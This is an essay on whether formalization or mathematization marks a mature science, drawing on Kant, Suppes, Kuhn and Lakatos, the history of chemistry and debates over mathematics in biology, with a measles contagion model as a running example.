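# Whether formalization is the mark of a mature science

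## What counts as formalization, and what counts as maturity

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether a field needs mathematics to count as a mature science. Kant held that a study of nature is proper science only as far as it contains mathematics, and the success of physics has kept his standard influential. Yet biologists, doctors and historians have built up knowledge that has lasted for generations, much of it recorded in words and diagrams. Some biologists expect equations to take over in time, but others doubt it. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* (Garte, Marshall and Kauffman, 2025), for example, attributes the shortage of precise laws in biology partly to limits of mathematics itself.

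This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, since a definition of "scientific theory" can settle the matter before anyone has examined a field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) sorts philosophers' definitions into three families. On the syntactic view, a theory is a set of sentences organized by axioms, and anything nobody can reconstruct that way is not theoretical. On the semantic view, a theory is a collection of mathematical models, which excludes anything nobody can model mathematically. On the pragmatic view, a theory also includes analogies, skills and standard examples, and mathematics is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Philosophers who start from the syntactic or semantic view will find that every mature science is formal, but only because their definition has already excluded the informal ones.

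### One claim about contagion, stated four ways

An informal theory is one whose central claims people state and apply in ordinary or technical language, with or without diagrams. A small example is the theory that measles passes from the sick to people who have never had it, and that an outbreak fades once too few of those people remain.

A health officer who records the new cases each week, say 4, 11, 30, 52, 31 and 9, has quantified the outbreak. Quantification is measuring or counting things, and it requires no mathematical theory of them. An officer who blamed bad air could have compiled the same list. But quantification does presuppose some structure in the things quantified. Suppes (1967) points out in *What Is a Scientific Theory?* that a scientist cannot apply a number directly to an object, but can show that some operation on objects has the same structure as an operation on numbers,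 as when putting two stones in one pan of a balance works like addition. Fisher, in *Kuhn and Measurement*, reports the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's observation that scientists often cannot get figures that compare well with theory until they know which figures to look for. An officer who already suspects contagion, for example, will record who shared a house with whom.

Next, the equation. Let S be the number of people who can still catch measles, I the number now infectious and N the population of the town:

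change in I per day = β × S × I / N − γ × I

Here β is the number of people one sick person would infect per day if everyone else could catch the disease, and γ is the rate at which the sick recover. If β is 0.5 and people stay infectious for eight days on average (both figures are invented), then γ is 0.125. The number of sick people grows while β × S / N is larger than γ, and starts to fall when S / N drops below γ / β, which is one quarter. The equations replace "too few" with "less than a quarter of the town". This is an example of mathematization, which is formalization that uses mathematical objects such as equations, probabilities or graphs.

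This precision requires an unrealistic assumption, because multiplying S by I treats everyone as mixing evenly with everyone else. Gunawardena (2014), a systems biologist who uses "formal" only for mathematical models, describes the general tradeoff in *Beware the tail that wags the dog*. People who work with an informal model can leave some assumptions in the background, tolerate ambiguity and revise as they go, but they can't reason very far with it. A formal model makes every assumption explicit and allows long deductions, but the modeler may have to guess the exact form of a relation to get started, and has to derive everything again after even a tiny change in the assumptions.

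Axiomatization is the strictest kind of formalization, in which all results follow from a stated list of assumptions. For measles, the assumptions might be these. The town is closed. At any moment each person is susceptible, infectious or immune, and people move only from susceptible to infectious and from infectious to immune. Every pair of people is equally likely to meet on a given day, and a meeting between an infectious and a susceptible person has a fixed chance of passing on the disease. Each infectious person has the same chance of recovering on any day, however long they have been ill. For a large town, the equation follows from these assumptions, and the threshold of one quarter becomes a theorem. This adds no new knowledge about measles, but a reader who doubts the threshold can now see which assumptions to question.

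Few scientists go that far, even in fields that everyone calls mature. Suppes (1968) defended formalization in *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, though he didn't require the strictest logical kind; a theory stated in the language of set theory was enough. Yet he conceded that none of the century's historically important papers on relativity or quantum mechanics had a clearly formalized style. Self-contained axioms for special relativity had been in print for over thirty years, but few physicists seemed aware of them. Axioms can also lack a clear connection to the things they are meant to describe. The logician Hans Hermes defined mass in pure logical notation: roughly, one body has α times the mass of another if both come to rest when they collide and the other was moving α times as fast. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he gave no rules for connecting a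 mass in his system with the mass of an actual thing. Physics became the model of a mature science through mathematization, and it didn't need axioms to do so.

### Formalization without mathematics

Formalization means stating a theory so that people can study its form, and reason with it, apart from its subject matter. Mathematics is the main way to do this, but a diagram with no quantities can also do it. For example, a diagram of measles might have one box each for the susceptible, the infectious and the immune, with an arrow from each box to the next. Without the labels, someone who has never heard of measles can still work out that nobody passes through the middle box twice, and can use the same diagram for the spread of a rumour.

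In one account from the philosophy of biology, which rests on this separation of form from content, the exact sciences are those with formalized theories and the inexact sciences are those without. Formalization here is broader than mathematization, and Mendel, Weismann and Darwin formalized their theories by quite different means. Exactness is a practice as well as a state of a science. Scientists practise it when they use a theory to decide which phenomena belong to their subject, and when they bring their theoretical models into line with their models of the data. In an inexact science they accept some mismatch. An epidemiologist might work both ways in one week, treating a ferry outbreak as a textbook case of even mixing and accepting a rough fit for a school outbreak.

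In this broad sense, Darwin formalized a good part of his theory in plain English, though he stated and applied it informally. His reasoning about selection requires only things that vary, pass on their variations and leave different numbers of descendants, whatever those things are. If that counts as formalization, hardly any mature field lacks it. The claim that maturity requires formalization is then hard to dispute but uninformative, and the live dispute is about whether maturity requires mathematization.

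### Signs of maturity

A mature science is a field with settled core knowledge on which later work builds. Whether the core is settled is hard to see from outside, so people judge by consensus within the field, successful prediction, and practical control over the things studied. Fields show one of these signs without another more often than one might expect. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries but had no control over them. Farmers improved their cattle long before anybody had a good theory of heredity. Consensus is the easiest of the three to fake, since a school can produce it by expelling dissenters.

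A field can also predict outcomes without understanding them. A formal prediction rule is a fixed formula or algorithm that turns data into a forecast, whether or not a theory explains why it works. A hospital could use one to forecast which measles patients will develop pneumonia without knowing why those patients develop it. Whether such success makes a field mature depends on what one expects of a mature science, prediction alone or explanation too.

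Kuhn had treated a shared paradigm, a model achievement from which researchers learn what problems to work on, as a sign of maturity, which is close to treating consensus as the sign. In 1970, in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, he added four conditions that mostly concern prediction. First, work in the field must yield concrete predictions for some range of natural phenomena. Second, the predictions must succeed consistently for an interesting part of that range. Third, the techniques of prediction must be based on a theory that justifies them, explains their limited success and suggests how to improve them. Fourth, improving the techniques must be difficult, sometimes demanding the greatest talent. Ptolemy's astronomy did well on consistency because its errors stayed within known limits. Astrologers, with a few exceptions such as the tides, could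 not say in advance which of their predictions would come true.

Mathematics is not among the four conditions, though it would help with several of them. Kuhn's own examples suggest that a field can mature before it becomes mathematical. He used "proto-sciences" for fields that yield testable conclusions but no clear-cut progress, and he counted the study of heredity and of phylogeny (the descent of species) among them only up to the middle of the nineteenth century. Darwin published then, but the mathematics of population genetics came in the twentieth century. Kuhn also denied that he was offering a recipe. He thought that social scientists who hoped to raise their field's status by legislating agreement on fundamentals had badly misread him, and he repeated a line he had first written about mathematical theories: "maturity comes most surely to those who know how to wait".

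The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished mature from immature science by how researchers arrive at their next theory. In mature science, they work within research programmes. A programme has a hard core that they agree not to give up, a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust, and, from the start, a general plan for building the belt. The plan lets them anticipate new facts and the kinds of theory they will need. In immature science, they patch their theories each time they are surprised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes his scale as a continuum, on which a programme can move down and sometimes back up.

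Equations and statistics alone did not impress Lakatos. He suspected that statistical techniques in the social sciences served mainly to produce "phoney corroborations". He also counted Planck's radiation formula of 1900 as a patch, because although it succeeded by the usual tests, no research programme had led to it. He observed that scientists call such hypotheses "formal" as a reproach.

A more recent criterion comes from *What Makes a Mature Science* (2025), by a group of bloggers writing as Slime Mold Time Mold. It proposes that a science begins to mature when its practitioners describe their subject in terms of entities (the parts), properties (how the parts differ) and rules (how the parts interact). Chemists have a short list of elements, 118 at present, and rules for combining them. Biologists are partway there, with five nucleotide bases and 22 amino acids used in proteins, but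 also cell types and species with fuzzy boundaries. Psychologists have barely begun. The description must also have definite consequences, including ones that nobody intended. In antiquity, Philo of Byzantium named an entity when he explained combustion by "atoms of fire", but nothing in particular followed from his explanation.

None of this requires equations, since one can list parts and rules in words. But drawing unplanned consequences from rules means reasoning with their form, which is something close to formalization in the broad sense. By this criterion, Slime Mold Time Mold judge natural selection too general to organize biology, because anything that varies and reproduces can be one of its entities. Yet natural selection is among the things biologists agree on most firmly. The criterion seems to describe well how chemistry matured, but to work less well as a test for other fields.

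### Necessary, sufficient, or a useful sign

Someone who calls formalization the mark of a mature science may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence: that no field matures without it, that any field with it is mature, or that it is a useful but sometimes misleading sign of maturity.

The claim that formalization is sufficient for maturity is the easiest to attack. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the cooling of the planet that the Earth was about 100 million years old, which was far too young for evolution as Darwin described it. Gunawardena judges that the mathematics may have been correct but led to wrong science. One bad estimate does not make a whole field immature, but Lakatos's complaint about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap comes closer to describing an immature field. By Lakatos's account, Carnap set out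 to show how facts partially confirm scientific theories, solved many problems that were increasingly of his own making, and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

Formalization could still be a useful sign of maturity if mathematized fields tend to have the other marks of maturity more often than other fields do. Two things would undermine this inference. First, a field may use mathematics because it is fashionable. Gunawardena writes that among professional economists "what is not mathematical is not taken seriously", and in such a field the presence of mathematics is evidence of what colleagues reward. Second, maturity may come first and make the mathematics possible. Even in mathematics, definitions can arrive late. Lakatos reconstructed the history of the rule that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equal two. A picture frame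 breaks the rule (16 − 32 + 16 = 0), and mathematicians found out what they ought to mean by a polyhedron by arguing over such cases with informal proofs.

One can also apply the sign to the future, by asking whether anyone will formalize a young theory that is still stated in words. The natural evidence is a base rate, here the share of comparable past theories that were later formalized. This rate depends on which past theories are used for comparison (the reference class), since theories that survived into textbooks may have a different record from all the theories that people once proposed. The answer matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, because many of their frameworks, the sets of concepts they use to reason about whether AI systems will pursue the goals intended for them, are still informal.

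A single counterexample would refute the claim that formalization is necessary for maturity, but a good one is hard to establish. The field must contain a theory that is informally final, meaning that specialists continue to accept its core in informal form and need nothing that later mathematics adds to it. It is not enough that nobody has mathematized the field yet. A claim of informal finality is weakened if mathematicians had to correct the core, if users had to calculate to apply it, or if specialists accepted it only after mathematics had answered an objection that verbal argument could not. A theory can still be informally final if somebody has written an equation for it or researchers test it with statistics. Any verdict is provisional, because mathematics that specialists need may still be developed.

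Much also depends on what one takes the core to be. Darwin persuaded most scientists of his time, in words, that species descend with modification from earlier ones. He failed to persuade them that natural selection was the cause, and by Gunawardena's account, most biologists accepted it only after population geneticists had shown mathematically how variation persists and how small advantages spread. So common descent may be informally final, but on this account natural selection was not. The measles claim splits in the same way. We can say without an equation that the disease passes from person to person, but a health officer who has to decide how many children to vaccinate needs one to work out how many is "too few".

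## Philosophical arguments for a mathematical standard

Kant made the boldest argument that science must be mathematical, concluding in the preface to his *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786) that any study of a particular part of nature contains "only as much proper science as there is mathematics therein". People who quote this line usually leave out his reasoning, which concerns certainty and has little to do with measurement. In 1968, Suppes argued more modestly that formalization is useful to scientists whether or not it makes them certain.

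### Kant's argument

Kant begins by requiring that knowledge in a proper science be apodictically certain, which means that whoever has it knows that it is necessarily true. A farmer who has seen the sun rise every day of his life is sure that it will rise tomorrow, but his certainty is only empirical, so by Kant's standard what he has is knowledge "improperly so-called".

Experience cannot supply the stricter kind of certainty, because it shows how things are, not that they must be so. A proper science therefore needs what Kant calls a pure part, which people can know a priori, that is, without relying on experience. The other parts may be empirical as long as they rest on the pure part.

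The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Science* explains that Kant thought philosophers could study the laws of nature in general, such as the law that every event has a cause, without mathematics. But physics is about a particular kind of thing, namely bodies. Kant says that to know a particular kind of thing a priori is to know it from its mere possibility, and a consistent concept isn't enough to show that the thing is possible. McNulty (2023), in *What Mathematics and Metaphysics of Corporeal Nature Offer to Each Other*, cites Kant's example of a figure enclosed by two straight lines. The description isn't contradictory, but such a figure can't exist in space. To know that a thing is possible, and not just the thought of it, we need an instance of it, and to know this a priori we need to produce the instance without relying on experience.

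Kant calls a direct representation of a single thing an intuition, whereas a concept is general. To construct a concept is to exhibit an intuition of it a priori, as geometers do. Someone who merely analyses the concept of a triangle finds three sides and three angles, but never discovers what the angles add up to. A geometer draws a triangle, extends one side, adds a line parallel to another, and sees that the angles add up to two right angles. She has drawn only one triangle, but her proof uses nothing peculiar to it, so it holds for all triangles.

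Kant argues that a proper science must be certain, that certainty requires an a priori part, and that an a priori part about a particular kind of thing requires constructing concepts. Since he defines mathematics as the construction of concepts, he concludes that there can be no proper science of any particular kind of thing without mathematics.

### What Kant meant by applying mathematics

In *Kant's conception of proper science*, van den Berg (2009) argues that Kant's requirement of mathematics comes from his demand for apodictic certainty, not from a demand for measurement. Such certainty is one of three conditions he finds in Kant. A proper science must also be systematic, so that its concepts form an ordered whole, as "gold" and "silver" fall under "metal". And it must be objectively grounded, giving the reasons why things are so as well as reasons for believing that they are. The eclipses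 of Jupiter's moons, for example, give astronomers a reason to believe that light takes time to travel, but they don't explain why it does. Linnaeus's classification likewise places the lion among the felines without explaining why it is one. Measuring requires someone to choose an actual object as the unit, which is an empirical matter, and it plays no part in Kant's argument for mathematics, so the health officer's weekly list of measles cases would not count towards meeting his standard.

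Van den Berg's example is gravity. Newton proved that if a body moves in an ellipse, and the line from one focus to the body sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then a force pulls the body toward that focus and weakens with the square of the distance. Astronomers observe that the planets move this way around the Sun, so such a force pulls them toward the Sun. Because the proof is a priori, van den Berg says, the conclusion counts for Kant as apodictically certain. The mathematics provides the certainty but not the explanation, because gravity holds the planets in their orbits.

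McNulty (2014), in *Kant on Chemistry and the Application of Mathematics in Natural Science*, makes the standard look even stricter. On his reading, scientists may apply mathematics only where they can coordinate the concepts of their science with concepts that mathematicians can construct. In physics, they can do this for motions and for whatever reduces to motions. Blomme, in *Kant's Conception of Chemistry in the Danziger Physik*, explains why motion has this special role. Things outside us affect our senses only through changes in spatial relations over time, which are motions. We can also construct motion a priori, because moving a point in imagination draws a line.

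An equation is therefore not enough for Kant. The β in the measles equation is an infection rate that researchers have to estimate from cases, and no a priori principle ties it to the motion of anything. Most of what people now call mathematical science, including epidemiology, economics and population genetics, would be improper science by his standard. People who cite Kant to argue for more equations in these fields are relying on a much weaker requirement than his.

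### Chemistry as the test

Kant applied his argument to chemistry himself, and chemistry failed. Chemists would have needed a law by which the parts of matter approach or withdraw from each other, perhaps in proportion to their densities, so that one could exhibit a reaction a priori as a set of motions in space. He doubted that they would ever find one. Until they did, chemistry was a "systematic art". (Psychology did even worse. Inner experience has only the one dimension of time, which leaves little to construct with, and nobody can take thoughts apart and recombine them at will.)

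Kant counted chemistry as a "rational" science, one with a system and laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1787 he named Georg Stahl, who had turned metals into a powdery calx and back again, alongside Galileo and Torricelli as people who had used experiments to get answers about nature. He also knew that the mathematics of his day covered little of nature. *Kant's Legacy for the Philosophy of Chemistry* (van Brakel, 2006) quotes physics lectures from 1785 in which Kant said that mathematical propositions can explain the fall of snow, but not why vapours turn into drops.

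Chemists began to use numbers almost at once. Jeremias Benjamin Richter took his doctorate in 1789 at Königsberg, where Kant taught, with a dissertation on the use of mathematics in chemistry. Three years later he began to publish his stoichiometry, the calculation of the proportions in which substances combine. Richter measured how much of each base neutralizes a given quantity of an acid, and found that the amounts of the bases are in the same ratio whichever acid is used. In a table that Ernst Gottfried Fischer compiled from Richter's results in 1802, 1,000 parts of sulphuric acid neutralize 859 parts of soda or 1,605 parts of potash. It takes 1,405 parts of nitric acid to neutralize 859 parts of soda, so a chemist can predict that the same amount will neutralize 1,605 parts of potash.

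This is useful mathematics, but it isn't what Kant had asked for. Richter got his ratios by weighing things, which doesn't show that they had to be what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant already knew of quantitative facts about reactions and objected that chemists knew them only from experience. Richter himself wanted more than measured ratios. He believed that the combining quantities of the bases formed an arithmetic progression and those of the acids a geometric one, but neither pattern exists.

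Kant followed the chemistry of his time as it changed, but scholars disagree about whether he came to regard it as a proper science. Stahl had explained burning as the loss of phlogiston, a supposed matter of fire, while Antoine Lavoisier explained it as the gain of oxygen. In a note from 1789 or 1790, translated by Blomme, Kant writes that where Stahl has a substance losing phlogiston, Lavoisier has it gaining "pure air", and vice versa. He seems to have thought the two theories interchangeable. By 1795 he was writing that water consists of two kinds of air, as Lavoisier held. Van Brakel surmises that from then on Kant regarded chemistry as a proper science in a weak sense, with a pure part and an applied part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he kept his old requirements and that chemistry still failed them. Blomme agrees, on the grounds that nobody could exhibit Lavoisier's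 reactions as motions any better than Stahl's.

The second view seems more likely. Van Brakel's evidence shows that chemistry had become central to Kant's late notes and that he now often included it under "physics", but not that he thought anybody had constructed a chemical law a priori. He did try to prove a priori, in the unfinished work now called the *Opus postumum*, that space is filled with a fluid called caloric, or ether, which physicists later abandoned.

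Chemistry meanwhile advanced without a pure part. From around 1860 chemists drew molecules as letters joined by lines, with four lines for each carbon atom and one for each hydrogen. Drawing the possible arrangements shows that four carbons and ten hydrogens fit together in exactly two ways, and five carbons and twelve hydrogens in three. Chemists found two butanes and three pentanes, as the drawings predicted. The drawings did not show how atoms move, and some of the chemists who used them declined to treat them as pictures of where the atoms are. Yet they helped chemists work out the structure of indigo, which a German company was manufacturing on a large scale by 1897. By the end of the century structural chemistry had consensus, prediction and practical control.

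Chemists' structural formulas can be seen as mathematics, since they are graphs in the mathematician's sense, that is, points joined by lines. James Joseph Sylvester took the word "graph" from chemical notation in 1878, and Arthur Cayley worked out how to count the possible molecules of a given formula. But chemists had been drawing and using structural formulas before either man took an interest. The formulas are strong evidence against Kant's own standard, since nobody derived them a priori or reduced them to motions, but they are weak evidence against the looser claim that every mature science contains some mathematics.

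A defender of Kant can reply that chemistry became a mature science only in 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind. Two years later the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty lay in "equations which are too complicated to be soluble". Van Brakel has collected similar remarks from later years. The theoretical chemist Gernot Frenking wrote in 1998 that chemistry "as true science" was still developing, because quantum chemical research on many phenomena was at an early stage. Klaus Mainzer, at the same conference, called chemistry a science in Kant's sense because it uses more and more mathematics. The chemist Friedrich Paneth, however, argued in 1931 that chemistry was a true science even in branches with little or no mathematics.

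The dates support Paneth, because chemists had relied on carbon's four bonds for more than sixty years before quantum mechanics explained why carbon forms them. Quantum chemistry also doesn't meet Kant's standard. Physicists accepted Schrödinger's equation on the basis of experience, because the spectra they calculated from it matched the ones they measured. Electrons in quantum mechanics have no definite paths, so nobody can exhibit a reaction as parts of matter travelling along lines. Mainzer is right only if being a science in Kant's sense means using a lot of mathematics.

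### Which premise failed

If proper science required knowledge that things must be so, Kant would have had good reason to look for an a priori part in it. But even modern physics doesn't provide that certainty, so we should reject the demand for it.

The gravity example shows where the argument fails. Newton's theorem about ellipses is as certain today as it was in 1687, but the conclusion about the planets also depends on an observation that is only roughly true. Planets pull one another off exact ellipses, and even after astronomers had allowed for this, Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein accounted for the difference in 1915 with a theory in which the inverse-square law is an approximation and space doesn't follow Euclid's geometry, which Kant had thought we know a priori. A conclusion drawn from a theorem and an observation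 is no more certain than the observation. Mathematics lets scientists be certain about what follows from their assumptions, but it does the same for anyone who writes down a model, including the epidemiologist with her threshold of one quarter.

Kant's own physics raised a problem for the premise about construction. He held that matter fills space through attractive and repulsive forces, but McNulty points to a passage where he admits that on this view "we lack all means for constructing this concept of matter". The rival theory, in which hard particles move through empty space, can be constructed, so it does better on Kant's own test. Kant granted it that advantage but rejected it because he thought that its idea of absolute impenetrability was empty.

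Some philosophers, such as Michael Friedman, have kept Kant's idea that science has an a priori part but given up his claim that this part is permanent. Newton could not have stated or tested his laws of motion without new mathematics for rates of change, and Einstein could not have stated his theory of gravity without the geometry of curved spaces. In each case physicists needed the mathematics first, although a later theory might replace it. This argument is better than Kant's and gives a good explanation of why physics is mathematical. But it applies only to theories that nobody can state without mathematics, which excludes the theories of contagion and common descent.

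### Suppes's argument from usefulness

*The Role of Formal Methods in the Philosophy of Science*, another of Suppes's papers, explicitly abandons the search for foundations that are certain, a search he traces from Aristotle to Carnap. He doesn't think this makes formal methods pointless, and he asks for realism about both their limits and their potential. In *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, his case for stating theories in the language of set theory is a list of six benefits: explicitness, standardization, generality, objectivity, self-contained assumptions and minimal assumptions.

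His example of explicitness is probability. In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out axioms that begin with a set of possible outcomes, such as the six faces of a die, and a collection of events, which are sets of outcomes such as "an even number". Each event gets a number P that is never negative. The event that contains every outcome gets 1. If two events can't both happen, then

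P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

and the same holds for an infinite sequence of such events. The familiar rules follow, for example that P(not A) is 1 − P(A). Before Kolmogorov, Suppes says, there was confusion even about what sorts of things have probabilities.

Suppes acknowledged that the axioms leave some things open. They also fit things that nobody would call probabilities, such as the areas of patches in a one-hectare field. The debate about what probability means continued after 1933, though in his view at a higher level. Insurers and astronomers had been calculating with probabilities for well over a century before anybody provided satisfactory axioms, so the axioms improved a subject that already worked.

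Standardization is the benefit for which Suppes gave the least support. He expected students who know set theory to learn several sciences more easily if all of them were stated in it. He called this an empirical question and thought systematic evidence could probably be found to support his view, but he cited none.

For generality, his best example comes from quantum mechanics. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues calculated with infinite tables of numbers, called matrices. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger calculated with continuous waves. The two versions looked nothing alike, and physicists argued over whether they should describe atoms in discrete or continuous terms. But one can write any of Schrödinger's waves ψ as a sum of standard waves,

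ψ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + c₃φ₃ + …

much as a sound engineer breaks a note into its overtones. The list of numbers c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on then holds the same information as the wave, and any operation on the wave becomes a matrix that acts on the list. Mathematicians put this by saying that both versions are forms of one Hilbert space, a space with infinitely many dimensions in which lengths and angles still make sense. There is only one such space of the kind that the theory needs, apart from differences of labelling. Suppes concludes that the proof made the choice between the two versions irrelevant, at least in one clear sense. It didn't tell anyone what the wave is, and physicists still disagree about that. They also hadn't waited for the full proof. Schrödinger published a looser argument for the equivalence within months of his first paper on waves.

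Formalization can also make scientific disputes more objective. Psychologists who explained learning by stimulus and response had long disagreed with those who explained it by the choice of strategies. Suppes reports that for many of the standard experiments, precise versions of the two theories have models with the same structure. On those experiments at least, the schools were disagreeing about words, but this became clear only after both theories were stated formally.

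If a theory's assumptions must be self-contained, scientists have to state everything they rely on in advance. Suppes complained that physicists often discard unwanted solutions of an equation on "physical grounds" without having said beforehand what those grounds are. For example, the equation for when a thrown ball hits the ground has two solutions, one of them before the throw, and nobody minds if a physicist discards that one. But a scientist who can add assumptions whenever a theory fails can explain anything, and Suppes thought that psychologists and sociologists often added assumptions in this way.

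The last argument concerns minimal assumptions. Suppes showed that the basic equations of special relativity, which convert one observer's measurements of space and time into another's, follow from a single assumption about measured distances. It needn't be assumed separately that the observers move at a constant velocity relative to each other, because that follows too. He also proposed testing how well people understand a theory by asking what minimal assumptions it needs. The question makes sense for a branch of classical physics, but nobody has a serious answer to it for psychoanalysis.

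This is the closest Suppes comes to making formalization a mark of maturity, but his own evidence counts against it. The physicists who had never heard of the axioms for special relativity still understood the theory well enough to make predictions with it and build on it for decades, apparently without caring what its smallest set of assumptions was.

Suppes's case is much stronger for claims that something is impossible. The physicist Norman Campbell had maintained that temperature can't be measured fundamentally, meaning without relying on earlier measurements, because temperatures can't be physically added. Two volumes of gas at the same temperature don't combine into one that is twice as hot. Influential psychologists then adopted Campbell's view in their own field. Suppes replied that one can build a scale from judgments that two differences are equal, without any adding, and that anyone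 who had tried to prove Campbell's claim would have noticed this. He made the same complaint about linguists who declared that conditioning could not "in principle" explain how people learn language but never defined "in principle". A single working example can support a claim that something is possible, but showing that no method will work requires saying exactly what counts as a method, which is hard to do informally.

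Suppes ended with a bolder claim about scientific disputes: "There is no other general means of resolving conceptual conflict in science." The dispute between Stahl's followers and Lavoisier's is a counterexample. It was partly conceptual, since Kant could translate one theory into the other almost line by line, much as physicists later translated wave mechanics into matrix mechanics. Nobody formalized either theory, yet most chemists had settled on Lavoisier's by about 1800. They had found that metals got heavier when burned, which was hard to reconcile with Stahl's theory that burning metals lost something.

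Constantine Politis had already criticized formalization in *Limitations of Formalization* (1965) when Suppes wrote. Politis considered the strict logical kind, in which one can decide mechanically whether a string of signs is a formula and whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. Its defenders valued it mainly for making the form of a proof explicit. Politis argued that this justification runs into serious difficulties, and that logicians and mathematicians validate many of their statements by procedures that formal deduction doesn't adequately represent. His criticism doesn't refute Suppes, because it concerned logic and mathematics and Suppes asked for something looser. But if mathematicians have reasons for accepting a result that its formal version leaves out, scientists very probably do too. Suppes himself accepted that people need informal criticism to judge whether a formalization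 captures the intended idea.

### Physics as the model

Suppes often pointed out that Archimedes, Ptolemy and Newton all wrote their science to the standards of the geometry of their day. Since Newton, mathematicians have raised their standards of rigour, and physicists have mostly not followed. Suppes therefore admitted that the founding papers of relativity and quantum mechanics are informal in style. He added that even John von Neumann's 1932 book on quantum mechanics gives axioms for Hilbert space but none for the physics. If formalization in Suppes's sense were the mark of a mature science, physics would have been more mature in 1687, when Newton published the *Principia*, than in 1925, when quantum mechanics was being founded.

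The expectation that other sciences will become mathematical as physics did owes much to the physicist Eugene Wigner. In a 1960 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, he observed that Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about four per cent, yet it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million. Mathematicians had developed many of the concepts that physicists use with no thought of physics, and Wigner called their fitness for it a miracle that we neither understand nor deserve. But his main examples all came from physics, and some biologists answer that mathematics has been far less effective in their field. Such success stories also leave out the mathematics that never found a use. Wigner himself was more cautious than his title suggests. He thought that physicists owed much of their success to studying regularities that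 hold regardless of most surrounding circumstances, and he listed false theories that had given amazingly accurate results, including Bohr's early model of the atom and Ptolemy's epicycles.

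## Arguments that biology cannot be reduced to equations

Biologists who say that mathematics has done less for them than for physicists can mean different things. Some mean only that biology has few exact laws so far. Others think living things are too complicated for compact laws ever to be found. Garte and colleagues, whose title reverses Wigner's, hold that no mathematical description of evolving life could ever be complete. Evidence that biology has few exact laws so far is easy to find, but it does little to show that a complete description is impossible.

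### Few exact laws so far

Krakauer, Collins and colleagues (2011), in *The challenges and scope of theoretical biology*, take an explanatory theory to be a model of mechanisms from which people can deduce results in many different situations. By that standard they find that biology has matched physics in only a few areas, and on a more modest scale. They name population biology, population genetics and the theory of scaling. Scaling looks the most like physics. An animal's resting metabolic rate Y depends on its body mass M roughly as

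Y = Y₀ × M^(3/4)

where Y₀ is a constant. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. One proposed explanation is that natural selection has shaped the branching network of blood vessels so that it wastes as little power as possible.

Pigliucci (2012), in *On the Different Ways of "Doing Theory" in Biology*, doubts that any of the usual candidates is a biological law. He thinks the scaling rule is better understood as a direct result of physical laws. Under the Hardy–Weinberg principle in genetics, if a gene has two versions with frequencies p and q, and people mate at random with nothing else disturbing the frequencies, the three possible pairs occur with frequencies p², 2pq and q². If the rarer version has a frequency of 0.1, one person in a hundred has two copies. This holds everywhere, but only because it is arithmetic, and Pigliucci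 finds it strange to call something a law of nature if it has no empirical content. Ecologists' equations for population growth do have empirical content, but they have repeatedly failed tests. He also lists the seven principles of a proposed general theory of ecology, including that resources are finite and that all organisms are mortal, and sympathizes with readers who find them disappointing.

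Biology may be less mathematical than physics because it is younger. *The Natural Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* (2019) points out that physics had already developed for about three centuries when people began to marvel at its mathematics. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody can test it without specifying how much longer biologists should wait.

Exceptions and blurred boundaries are weaker evidence than they seem. Garte and colleagues emphasize that nobody can define "species" or "gene" exactly, but physicists model the Earth's atmosphere even though it has no exact edge. Krakauer and colleagues say they would worry more about a biological theory that had no exceptions. A lack of formal theory is also not always a loss. Krakauer (2007), in *Theoretical Biology*, complained that mathematical work in the field often restates what readers already know in more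 rigorous language.

### Too complicated for compact laws

Krakauer and colleagues also explain why general laws are hard to find in biology. One reason is frozen accidents, chance events that later evolution builds on and can't easily undo. (Francis Crick thought the genetic code might be one.) Another is that events at different scales affect each other. A physicist can ignore nuclear forces when calculating a planet's orbit, but genes influence social behaviour, which in turn affects which genes are active. Environments also vary, and because many biological processes are non-linear, small differences can have large effects. Krakauer and colleagues put the share of biology that can be predicted from basic physical law at "effectively zero", although everything in biology obeys physical law. The biologist Jacques Monod, quoted in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*,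 similarly called the biosphere "compatible with first principles but not deducible from these principles".

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued for decades that biology is an autonomous science and not an unfinished branch of physics. He made his last full statement of this view in *What Makes Biology Unique?* (2004). Organisms carry genetic programs with a long history, so a biologist can ask both what triggers a behavior and why it evolved. A warbler flies south because the days are getting shorter, and also because its ancestors that flew south survived the winter. Only the first kind of question makes sense for a falling stone. Mayr also stressed that the members of a species all differ, unlike electrons, and that biologists build their theories mainly from concepts such as competition and selection rather than from laws.

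Mayr gives good reasons not to judge biology by how much it resembles physics, but they are not reasons to expect biology to do without mathematics. Statistics is the mathematics of populations whose members differ, and geneticists developed a good deal of it to study such populations.

History also makes biology more regular. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, all known life shares an ancestry, so many mechanisms of inheritance and development are nearly universal, and what biologists learn from yeast or flies often holds for people. An accident that became fixed early enough in evolution is almost as useful to biologists as a law. General theories also don't have to be compact equations. Organic chemistry students learn a long list of rules for turning one molecule into another, which Krakauer and colleagues compare to the grammars of computer science. The rules show which new molecules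 could form, though chemists still need physics to work out which reaction will happen. Complexity is therefore a poor argument against formalization in general, though it is a good reason not to expect a biological version of Newton's laws.

### The engine block

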